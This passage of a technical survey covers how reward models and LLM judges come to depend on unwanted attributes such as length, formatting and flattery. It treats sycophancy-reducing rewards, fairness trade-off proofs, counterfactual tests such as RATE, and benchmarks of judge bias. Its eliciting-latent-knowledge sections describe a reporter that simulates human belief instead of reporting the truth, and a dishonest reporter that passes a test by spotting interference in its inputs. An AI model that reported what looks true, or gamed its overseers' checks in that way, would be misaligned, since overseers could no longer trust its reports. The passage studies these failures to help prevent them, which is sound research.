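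They built that reward by hand instead of learning it from preferences. For each of 800 questions, a language model wrote two contexts with opposing evidence, and the original policy answered under each without any pressure. These answers serve as baselines. Another model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares each new response with the baseline for the same evidence. The reward has five terms:

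- **Pressure resistance** is higher when the response does not contradict the baseline.
- **Context fidelity** is higher when the baseline implies the response.
- **Position consistency** applies only when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards taking the side of the evidence.
- **The agreement penalty** subtracts points for hedging and for expressing the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** repeats the formula for context fidelity on questions in mathematics and physics.

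The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one term at a time while training Llama-3.1-8B.

| Term removed | Shift under pressure (lower is better) | Fidelity to evidence (higher is better) | Difference between opposing contexts (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
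| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing one term from the reward mainly worsened one measure and left the others nearly unchanged. In particular, a policy can learn to resist pressure while becoming much less faithful to the evidence, and a single sycophancy score would hide this difference. The design partly produces this pattern, because the measures use the same comparison model as the reward and nearly the same formulas.

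Tests with other material are more convincing. On prompts that suggested a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from training, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, but remained between 53% and 64%. On factual questions with explicit pressure, Llama-3.1 had shifted very little to begin with (0.030) and did not improve.

The formula applies the agreement penalty even when the evidence supports the user, so a correct answer that agrees with the user loses points. The other terms have to outweigh this loss, and a developer who set the penalty too high would train the policy to contradict users who are right. The baselines record what the policy said without pressure, and if that was false, the reward is higher for repeating the mistake.

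### When only the appearance of truth is available

All these methods need examples in which a person or another model can tell the better answer from the worse. They are hardest to apply when nobody can check the variable. If the variable is truth, for example, labellers can then judge only whether an answer looks true, and an evaluator can fit their labels perfectly by predicting what looks true to them.

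*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecast video looks good. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its internal state, but the video appears to show a safe diamond.

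The proposed remedy is a reporter, an additional output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters fit those cases equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms, while the human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

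More labels of the same kind don't help, and labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If an undetected trick fools the labellers in 2% of the training cases, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 98%. Pairs of cases with the same video but a different fate for the diamond would teach the right dependence, but labellers can't label them by watching the video. Friedl (2026) has since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which map how variables affect one another and an agent's decisions.

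### Penalising what lies downstream

Without labels, one can try to make an evaluator depend on a variable by discouraging it from using others. The diamond's fate affects the video, which in turn affects what people believe. A direct translator needs only the variables upstream of the video, while a human simulator needs the video itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for using downstream parts of the predictor. In 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest for solutions, and several of the 197 entries developed this idea. *ELK prize results* describes the entries and gives a counterexample to each family of proposals.

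Some entries penalised the number of variables that the reporter reads. This fails when the predictor can compute what people will believe from fewer variables than it needs to compute the truth. Suppose it computes early on that an attack on the camera will succeed. That is enough to predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but working out where the diamond went takes further computation, so the penalty favours the human simulator. The same kind of counterexample defeats another version, which trains a second model to reconstruct the video from the variables that the reporter reads and penalises the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds.

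These counterexamples rely on the reporter choosing different variables for different inputs. Fixing the variables in advance would prevent this, but a predictor may have no fixed place for a given fact. It might store a running list of statements about the world, with the diamond's location wherever there was room. Giving the reporter a random selection of variables also fails if simulating a person takes far fewer variables than finding the truth, because almost any selection large enough to find the truth will also be large enough to simulate the person.

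Other entries compressed the predictor's state before the reporter read it, much like an information bottleneck, to try to discard the details needed to simulate a person. But the shortest summary that can still answer people's questions may be a description of what people would believe, since it leaves out everything they wouldn't understand. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a model could compute such a summary efficiently, so this objection is less certain than the others.

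A more direct approach is to reward the reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's state. When two situations would produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answer to both, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter could also get this reward without tracking the truth, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the video.

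One entry came close to changing a single attribute while holding the rest fixed. Its method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "stolen", reruns the later computation, and has people judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by monitoring one part of the state for signs of interference, interpreting any it found as a coded description of the hypothetical theft, and giving the answers a person would expect.

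The contest awarded 32 prizes, and Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. That standard is demanding because a counterexample only needs to show that a training objective would permit a human simulator in some possible predictor, whether or not training on real data would produce one. The organisation says such situations may or may not arise in practice.

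Better labellers would narrow the gap but not close it. Some entries proposed training the reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter could instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat more careful than any in the training data, and would then give false answers wherever that judge could still be fooled.

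## Where do the requirements conflict?

No evaluator can satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together if the attribute is related to the label, as length is related to quality when good answers tend to be long. In the proofs below, R is the score, Y is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and A is the attribute.

### Three short proofs

Independence excludes sufficiency. The share of good responses at a given value of the attribute is

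P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σᵣ P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) · P(R = r | A = a).

Under sufficiency, responses with the same score are equally likely to be good, whatever their length. Independence requires the distribution of scores to be the same at every length. If both hold, long and short responses are good equally often, which contradicts the assumption that length and quality are related.

Independence and separation can hold together, but with a yes-or-no label the score is then useless. Let g(r) be the share of good responses that receive the score r, and b(r) the share of bad ones. Under separation, these shares are the same for long and short responses. If a fraction p of long responses and a different fraction p′ of short ones are good, independence requires

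p·g(r) + (1 − p)·b(r) = p′·g(r) + (1 − p′)·b(r), or (p − p′)(g(r) − b(r)) = 0.

Since p and p′ differ, g(r) must equal b(r) for every score, so good and bad responses have the same distribution of scores. A label with three levels allows an exception, though a contrived one. Suppose half of the long responses are excellent and half are poor, while all short ones are middling. A score that is high for every excellent response, no poor one and a random half of the middling ones satisfies both criteria and still carries information about quality.

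Separation and sufficiency together require perfect prediction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove this for scores that are probabilities. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average there equals the group's share of good items, p. Let x be the average score of bad items and y that of good items. Separation makes x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

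(1 − p)x + p·y = p.

In the running example, where length matches quality in 80% of responses, p is 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every bad response scores 0 and every good one scores 1. If p were the same in both groups, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. (Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration, but replacing each score by the share of good items that receive it makes the score calibrated and preserves separation.)

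Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of good items. If a calibrated score averages 0.1 for both long and short bad responses, then by the same equation it must average 0.975 for good long responses and 0.6 for good short ones.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the same conflict in yes-or-no verdicts while studying COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true because of an identity that holds in any group:

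false positive rate = p / (1 − p) · (1 − v) / v · (1 − false negative rate),

where p is the share of people who reoffend and v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If v and the false negative rate were equal for the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. For long and short responses in the running example, the factor would be 16.

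### What the conflict costs

Under independence, a yes-or-no judge of quality has to call the same share s of long and short responses good. Since 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones are good, its error rate is at least |0.8 − s| on the long responses and |0.2 − s| on the short ones. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for every s. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove more generally that under independence, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their shares of positive labels. The bound holds whatever features the judge uses, so a better adversary or a richer representation can't bring the sum below it.

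With equal numbers of long and short responses, this gives the 70% limit on accuracy mentioned earlier. The developer can still choose which responses the judge gets wrong. The table shows the best possible results for three values of s.

| Share called good | Errors on long responses | Errors on short responses | Accuracy if half are long | Accuracy if 90% are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 60% | 70% | 94% |
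| 50% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% | 46% |

The first row is misleading. On a test set where 90% of the responses are long, a judge with 94% accuracy looks excellent and satisfies independence, yet it is wrong about most short responses. Zhao and Gordon warn of the same problem for minority groups.

Relaxing independence raises the limit on accuracy proportionally. If the judge may rate long responses as good up to 20 percentage points more often than short ones, then by the same argument the error rates sum to at least 0.4, and the accuracy limit rises to 80%.

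Separation reduces accuracy less. A judge satisfies it, for example, if it is wrong about 10% of good and 10% of bad responses, whatever their length. If 80 of 100 long responses are good, this judge correctly calls 72 good and wrongly calls 2 good. If 20 of 100 short responses are good, the figures are 18 and 8. The verdict "good" is therefore right 97% of the time for long responses and 69% for short ones. A developer who used these verdicts to select training examples would get bad answers in 31% of the short examples and 3% of the long ones, although the judge's error rates are the same for both lengths.

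### Which tool imposes which criterion

The methods in the earlier sections don't all push a reward model towards the same criterion.

| Tool | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | Sufficiency, for groups that the input identifies |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Sufficiency, with the data source as the attribute |
| Unconditional MMD penalty | Independence |
| Adversary that predicts the attribute from raw scores | Independence |
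| Making two domains' representations indistinguishable | Independence from the domain |
| Conditional MMD penalty | Separation |
| DIR, with the chosen response stored first | Separation |
| FARO's "demographic parity" | Separation, on average only |
| Tied pairs and edited pairs | None of the three; they aim at invariance directly |

Some requirements can't be met together. Suppose a reward model scores individual mathematics solutions from two sources, and 70% of the solutions in one source are correct but only 40% in the other. IRM requires a given score to imply the same chance of correctness in both sources. Domain matching requires the scores to have the same distribution in both. By the first proof, no reward can meet both requirements, and even a perfect checker of correctness would violate domain matching.

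Penalties on different attributes can also conflict. In the earlier example with a cue that is right 90% of the time, a reward based on the cue alone satisfies IRM across sources. But in the first source the cue is favourable for 74% of long responses and 26% of short ones, so an unconditional penalty on length discourages using it. A reward computed from the cue and the length is fully independent of length only if it is constant or depends only on whether the two agree. Neither kind of reward carries any information about quality.

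The penalties have finite weights during training, so conflicting requirements produce a compromise rather than an outright failure. As a developer raises the weights, the reward model moves towards giving all responses the same score. The developer can detect this when the Bradley–Terry loss climbs towards 0.69, its value for equal scores, while every penalty falls towards zero. Veitch and colleagues call the conditions behind the two MMD penalties "generally incompatible", so working out which one fits the data is better than adding both as a precaution.

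A separation penalty conflicts with the main loss even when it is the only penalty, because ordinary training pushes the model toward sufficiency. This is why accuracy falls in the cue example when the reward no longer depends on length.

### When preference pairs escape

The proofs assume that the attribute is related to the label. In preference pairs stored in random order, the label records whether the first response won. This happens half the time for both men and women, and for both law and cooking questions, so an attribute of the person or the prompt is unrelated to the label. This is the second exception that Kleinberg and colleagues identify, so a reward model can satisfy all three criteria without being perfect or useless. It does so if its leads have the same distribution in every group and a lead of a given size is equally reliable across groups.

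The conflict returns if some groups' labels are more predictable than others'. Suppose labellers choose the better response 90% of the time in one group and 70% in the other, perhaps because the second group's pairs are closer in quality. A calibrated reward model that always identifies the better response scores it 2.20 points above the worse one in the first group and 0.85 points above it in the second. These margins satisfy sufficiency but violate independence and separation.

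Separation would require the model to agree with labellers equally often in both groups. It can't exceed 70% in the second group, so it would have to get worse in the first, for example by reversing its ranking in a random quarter of that group's pairs. With this change and leads of 0.85 points everywhere, the model would satisfy all three criteria, but it would be worse for the first group and no better for the second.

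Choi and colleagues, who developed FARO, want a reward model to be both fair and calibrated. They cite the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues as one reason why perfect fairness is often infeasible. For attributes of the rater, though, the obstacle depends on whether some groups' choices are harder to predict, not on unequal shares of positive labels. The theorem applies more directly to their census experiment, where each person has a separate label. The parity constraint reduced the calibration error there from 0.115 to 0.105, but this figure covers everyone together, and a model can be well calibrated overall while overestimating one group and underestimating another.

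Random ordering doesn't separate attributes of the response from the label, and pairing makes the conflict worse. In the running example, when a good and a bad response differ in length, the longer one is better in 94% of pairs. If independence requires the evaluator to prefer the first response equally often whether it is the longer or the shorter one, the error rates in the two cases must sum to at least 0.88. Accuracy then can't exceed 56%, compared with a limit of 70% for judging single responses.

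### When a complete answer has to be longer

Requirements to use one attribute and ignore another can also conflict. A developer may want the reward to rise when an answer gains a missing step but not when it gains words, yet adding a step takes words. Suppose the reward is s + 0.01w, where s is the number of necessary steps in the answer and w is the number of words, and each step takes 40 words. Adding a missing step then raises the reward by 1.4 points, one for the step and 0.4 for its words. A rule that longer answers must never score higher would forbid the whole increase, while allowing every effect of completeness would permit the 0.4 points for words as well.

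Fairness researchers met this problem in a well-known case of alleged sex bias in graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard this effect of sex through choice of department as fair, but a direct effect of sex on the decision as unfair. Full counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between the two. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in a model of the case without confounding, full counterfactual fairness implies equal overall admission rates for men and women. A university with Berkeley's pattern of applications would therefore violate it even if every department treated the sexes alike.

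Path-specific fairness constrains only the routes that the developer considers unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

E[ D(Π, a′) | W ] = E[ D | W ] for every value a′,

where D is the decision, Π is the set of unfair routes, and W is the information used to group similar people. D(Π, a′) is the decision if the attribute had been a′ along the unfair routes and had kept its real value along all the others. *SPARC* (2024), a later method of this kind, gives the example of diseases that occur mainly in one sex. A reward model for medical advice should likewise let a patient's sex affect which diagnosis scores well, but not how much it rewards a careful explanation.

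Chiappa and Gillam do this by correcting the variables that the attribute affects. Their method estimates how much of each variable comes from the attribute through an unfair path, removes that part and predicts from what remains. Earlier methods averaged over the affected variables or cancelled them out, which discarded information specific to each person.

In the example, blocking the route from steps to words to reward removes the 0.4 points that each step earns through its words. Words that no step accounts for still earn 0.01 points each, so 100 words of padding remain worth as much as a step. To remove the reward for padding, a developer has to apply the correction to the word count instead, requiring that it have no effect on the reward when the steps stay the same.

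Any such constraint also requires the developer to have a causal diagram and decide which of its routes are acceptable. That decision can vary from user to user, since a definition may be padding for an expert and a necessary step for a beginner. Hidden common causes are another problem. If careful writers include more steps and also make fewer mistakes, and nobody has recorded how careful they were, a simple regression will attribute part of the benefit of care to the steps. Unlike admissions records, text isn't already divided into variables, so someone has to identify the steps and padding in each answer. A developer who can do this reliably could reward completeness directly.

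### How much can data settle?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that some of the assumptions needed to establish counterfactual fairness can't be tested. Suppose a predictor measures how many standard deviations a person's result lies above or below their group's average. If results are normally distributed, this predictor satisfies independence. Whether it is also counterfactually fair depends on whether people would keep the same relative position in the other group. That depends on the correlation between each person's actual result and the result they would have had in the other group, which can't be measured because only one of the two is observed for each person.

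Some counterfactuals are easier to test with reward models. For example, a developer can write an answer with and without a compliment and score both versions. But nobody can obtain the answer that a writer would have produced with a different first language.

Silva was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), which argues that a model satisfying either criterion also satisfies the other, at most after a trivial modification. If that were right, every invariant reward model would be subject to the 70% limit. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the criterion, does derive demographic parity from it, but only under extra assumptions about the causal model. The running example violates such assumptions because length and quality are related although neither causes the other. In that example, the reward that equals quality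 is invariant to length but violates independence. The reward that records whether quality and length agree satisfies independence but is not invariant to length.

### Can a causal constraint leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They consider a college with limited places and a range of decision-makers who all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more diversity. Under mild conditions, they prove that for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness or full counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means there is another policy, requiring no more places, that all of these decision-makers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, dropping the constraint allowed both more graduates and a more diverse student body.

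In that simulation, path-specific fairness permitted only a lottery in which all applicants had the same chance. The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission. The constraint makes their chance equal to the average chance of admission across the test scores they might have had in the other racial group. No chance in that average can be higher than theirs, so everyone in the other group must also have the best chance. The remaining applicants' chances must equal an average over that group, so they are the same too.

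A reward model under a constraint like this would give every response the same score. But the proof assumes that changing an applicant's group could turn any test score into any other. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the result fails if the change adds a fixed number of points, because admission thresholds that differ by that number then satisfy the constraint. Adding a compliment to an answer is closer to this exception, while changing the writer's first language is closer to the case where only a lottery satisfies the constraint, as the theorem of Fawkes and Evans would suggest.

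The broader claim that constrained policies are dominated applies only partly to reward models, because it concerns decisions with a quota, which are more like keeping the best 30% of a pool of responses than like scoring them. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove an analogous result for ordinary equalized odds, so the claim isn't specific to causal criteria.

More importantly, the theorem evaluates every policy on one fixed population, whereas developers usually want a reward model to ignore length because they expect its relation to quality to change. In the IRM example, the reward that used length beat the cue-only reward in both training sources but did worse in a new source where long answers were usually bad. The objection still stands for a constraint meant to ensure fairness to a stable group of users. In that case, the developer should compare the results for each group with and without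 the constraint.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies decision-makers who value fairness as a benefit in itself. For a wide range of fairness measures, it finds that the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's utility still come from thresholds that differ between groups. For a filter that keeps responses above a certain score, lowering the threshold for short responses has the same effect as subtracting points from long ones, as the reward q − 0.6l does. The most efficient way to reduce a gap between groups can therefore be to treat otherwise identical responses differently, which counterfactual invariance forbids.

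Some of the harm may come from how a requirement is enforced rather than from the requirement itself. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) trained classifiers on three datasets with increasingly strong fairness penalties and measured the loss in each group. The penalties led to dominated models, meaning that another model could have reduced the loss for some group without raising it for any other. The paper proposes changing each group's weight in training instead. Most of the tools in the table above are penalties, so the same could happen to a reward model. A developer can check by training several reward models with different group weights and no penalty, then testing whether any of them is at least as accurate as the penalized model for every group and equally good on the fairness measure.

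## How can one find out what an evaluator depends on?

When the evaluator is a language model that explains its verdicts, a developer can read the explanations, but they may omit things that influenced the verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed that rate for Claude 3 Haiku by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the dates in those tests. Two other judges mentioned them in about half of their explanations on factual questions, yet their choices shifted by 32 and 37 points.

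A reward model gives no explanations at all, so a developer has to work from its scores and internal vectors.

### Correlations and averages

The easiest tests compare scores with the attribute in existing responses. In the running example, where length matches quality in 80% of responses, these tests give the wrong result for all three rewards.

| | r = q | r = q − 0.6l | r = 1 if q = l, otherwise 0 |
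|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score, long minus short | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect of length alone | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Share of responses whose score depends on length | 0% | 100% | 100% |

As before, the first two rows make the reward that ignores length look biased and the one that penalises length look neutral. The last two rows require knowing what each response would have scored at the other length.

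Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt removes the effect of the arbitrary constants in the rewards. When Fein and colleagues did this with 64 responses per prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across five reward models. But responses to the same prompt differ in quality, so even a within-prompt correlation can arise because better answers are longer.

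### Probes and erased directions

As the experiment with BERT showed, a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so a stronger test is to erase the information and check whether the scores change. Fein and colleagues did this with the vector h that the model's last layer converts into a score. They took the average h of wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average h of concise correct solutions, and rescaled the result to get a direction p of size 1. They then removed this direction from every vector:

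h′ = h − (p·h) p.

If the score is a linear function of h with weights w, erasing the direction p from h subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. When w·p is zero, the erasure changes no score, no matter how well a probe can predict length from the component of h along p.

But w·p is also proportional to the average score of the wordy solutions minus that of the concise ones. So erasing p at the last layer gives no more evidence that the model uses length than comparing the two averages does. Both tests are reliable only to the extent that the wordy and concise solutions match in everything except length. Erasing p also makes the two averages equal automatically, so testing whether it works as a repair requires other data.

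The repair mostly worked on other data. For an older reward model built on DeBERTa, the rank correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises wordy solutions, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. A rise is the right direction for a model biased against length, but a developer trying to lower the correlation would have rejected the repair. The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm.

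### Rewriting a response twice

Editing a response is the test that comes closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance. Changing tone or length means rewriting the text, and a language model that rewrites text tends to change other things too. If it also corrects typos, the change in score includes the effect of the corrections.

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, deals with this by rewriting twice. It applies to an attribute that each response either has or lacks:

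1. A language model rewrites the response to reverse the attribute, with instructions to change nothing else.
2. The language model rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten versions, and the score without the attribute is subtracted from the score with it.
4. The average of these differences over all responses is the estimated effect.

If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it, the difference for one response is

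δ = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute,

δ = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it.

The comparison doesn't use the original's score. The rewriter has corrected typos in both versions being compared, so the effect of those corrections on their scores cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Here are a reward model's scores for two of the reviews:

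| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. In the full experiment, the first two estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

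Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions:

- **Same side effects in both directions:** the rewriter is no more likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute than when it removes it.
- **Additive side effects:** the reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on features the rewriter never changes, and one that depends on features it may change. A typo therefore costs the same whether or not the response has the attribute.

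Length may well violate the first assumption. A model may add examples when it lengthens an answer, or drop caveats when it shortens one. If the examples are worth 0.3 points, every δ includes those points, and the second rewrite doesn't remove them. More specific instructions can help. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who also used second rewrites, told the model to keep the length about the same when making a vague answer more precise.

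### What RATE finds in real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing average scores gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller estimates for sentiment. Developers had built one of the models to reduce several biases of another, including length bias. RATE's estimates showed a smaller reduction in length bias than the averages did, and indicated that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

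Single rewrites also gave noticeably different estimates from double ones. The paper lists scores from one reward model, ArmoRM, for eight randomly chosen answers to factual questions, four long and four short. The originals score between 0.08 and 0.14. From these scores, one can calculate the effect of being long in three ways:

| Method | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | 0.014 |
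| Original compared with its rewrite | 0.019 |
| RATE | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but they show how a rewriter's general polish can look like a preference for length. Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by 0.029 on average, and shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004.

An average effect can also hide dependence. For the reward in the last column of the first table, RATE's average would be zero because length helps good responses and hurts bad ones. RATE also provides separate averages for responses that started out long and those that started out short. Here they would be +0.6 and −0.6, which would reveal the dependence.

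All these tests require someone to name the attribute first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding candidate attributes by generating possible explanations for a reward model's preferences and using edited responses to filter them. The method produced six potential biases when applied to 50 response pairs.

### Can a test certify separation?

An auditor can check separation without any rewriting, by testing whether score and length are independent among responses of equal quality. A good test is valid, meaning it rarely reports a dependence that doesn't exist (say, at most 5% of the time), and powerful, meaning it usually detects one that does.

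*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when the variable held fixed is continuous and the auditor assumes nothing else about the data, a test that keeps false alarms to 5% for every such distribution also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

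Conditional independence is hard to test when the variable held fixed is continuous, because no two responses have exactly the same value of it. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Suppose that digit of a response's quality raised both its length and its score. Score and length would be independent at any exact level of quality, but they would look dependent in any real dataset. A test designed to avoid false positives in every such case can't detect real dependence either.

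Separation holds the true label fixed, so a continuous attribute such as length causes no difficulty by itself. If the label is simply good or bad, the auditor can shuffle the lengths separately among the good and the bad responses, then check whether length and score are more strongly related in the real data than in the shuffled data. The theorem applies when quality is itself continuous, and also to sufficiency, which holds the score fixed.

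Rounding quality to a five-point rating makes the test possible, but the test can then report a violation even when the reward depends only on quality. Suppose that among answers rated 4, the long ones have an average quality of 4.1 and the short ones 3.9. A reward equal to quality then favours long answers by 0.2 points within that rating, and a test on enough answers will report a violation. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) discusses the usual justification for such grouping, which is the assumption that the distributions change smoothly as the conditioning variable (here, quality) changes.

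A developer who can edit responses can avoid the theorem's limits by assigning the attribute at random, because the theorem doesn't apply when the attribute's distribution at each level of quality is known. If a coin flip decides which responses get a compliment, the chance of a compliment is one half at every level of quality, so a shuffling test is valid.

Many practical tests guarantee only that false alarms become rare enough as the data grow, not at any particular sample size. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) proves that even these tests can't reliably detect every dependence, but constructs one that detects any dependence above a chosen threshold, given enough data. An auditor could therefore hope to rule out large violations of separation, but not to certify that there are none. False alarms are also common in practice, and He et al.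 trace them to errors in estimating how the average score and the average attribute depend on the conditioning variable.

### How current evaluators respond to edits

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with 28 kinds of edit that should not change which of two responses is better. In the benchmark it modifies, every correct mathematics solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the original score had partly measured whether the model recognized the format.

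Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, the training reduced the accuracy lost to edits from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the unedited questions, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions that each model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

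In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven reward models and eleven language-model judges. For most style attributes, they removed the attribute from the better response and added it to the worse one, then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Two reward models were 83.0% and 83.1% accurate on the original pairs, so an ordinary accuracy benchmark would not have distinguished them, but the edits reversed 11.4% and 23.3% of their correct verdicts, respectively.

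However, the 11.4% figure overstates the bias. The edits made 288 of that model's correct verdicts wrong but also corrected 243 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Many of the changed verdicts were probably close calls that any edit might have reversed.

The tests for sex and race also lack a control for irrelevant text. Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better response and left the other unchanged. This reversed 15% to 55% of the reward models' correct verdicts, but the models may have been penalising an irrelevant opening sentence rather than the mention of sex or race. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would separate the two explanations.

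*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language-model judges on formatted and plain versions of the same content. Four of them chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time on a sample where two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Three judges preferred padded answers, one was nearly neutral about length and one slightly preferred the shorter version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting in several judges, but no strategy reduced length bias in all of them.

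### Telling a judge to ignore an attribute

*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports on two judges instructed to ignore conversation length. Total length had a very small negative effect on their rankings, but conversations with longer individual turns still ranked higher. These are correlations across different conversations, so differences in quality may explain part of them.

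Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 as judges. They compared an ordinary prompt, a prompt that warned the judge about a specific bias, and a second pass in which the judge reviewed its verdict for that bias. The table gives the three judges' average share of correct verdicts when the wrong answer had the attribute the bias favors.

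| Attribute of the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Greater length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Polished formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |

A warning helped greatly with fake citations but not with length or formatting, the two attributes that developers most often want a judge to ignore. The second pass helped with all four attributes, but it helped less when the judge was told to look for bias in general than when it was told to look for a specific bias. On the length test, Claude's accuracy was 94.0% with the ordinary prompt, 94.8% after a general review and 98.6% after a review for length bias.

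As with DIR and flattery, a judge can do well on such tests by penalising the attribute instead of ignoring it. In the tests of citations, formatting and tone, and in Zhou and colleagues' test of length, the attribute always favoured the wrong answer. To detect overcorrection, a test should have the attribute favour the correct answer in half of the pairs. A judge that ignores the attribute will be equally accurate on both halves.

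## Do the constraints hold once a policy is trained against the evaluator?

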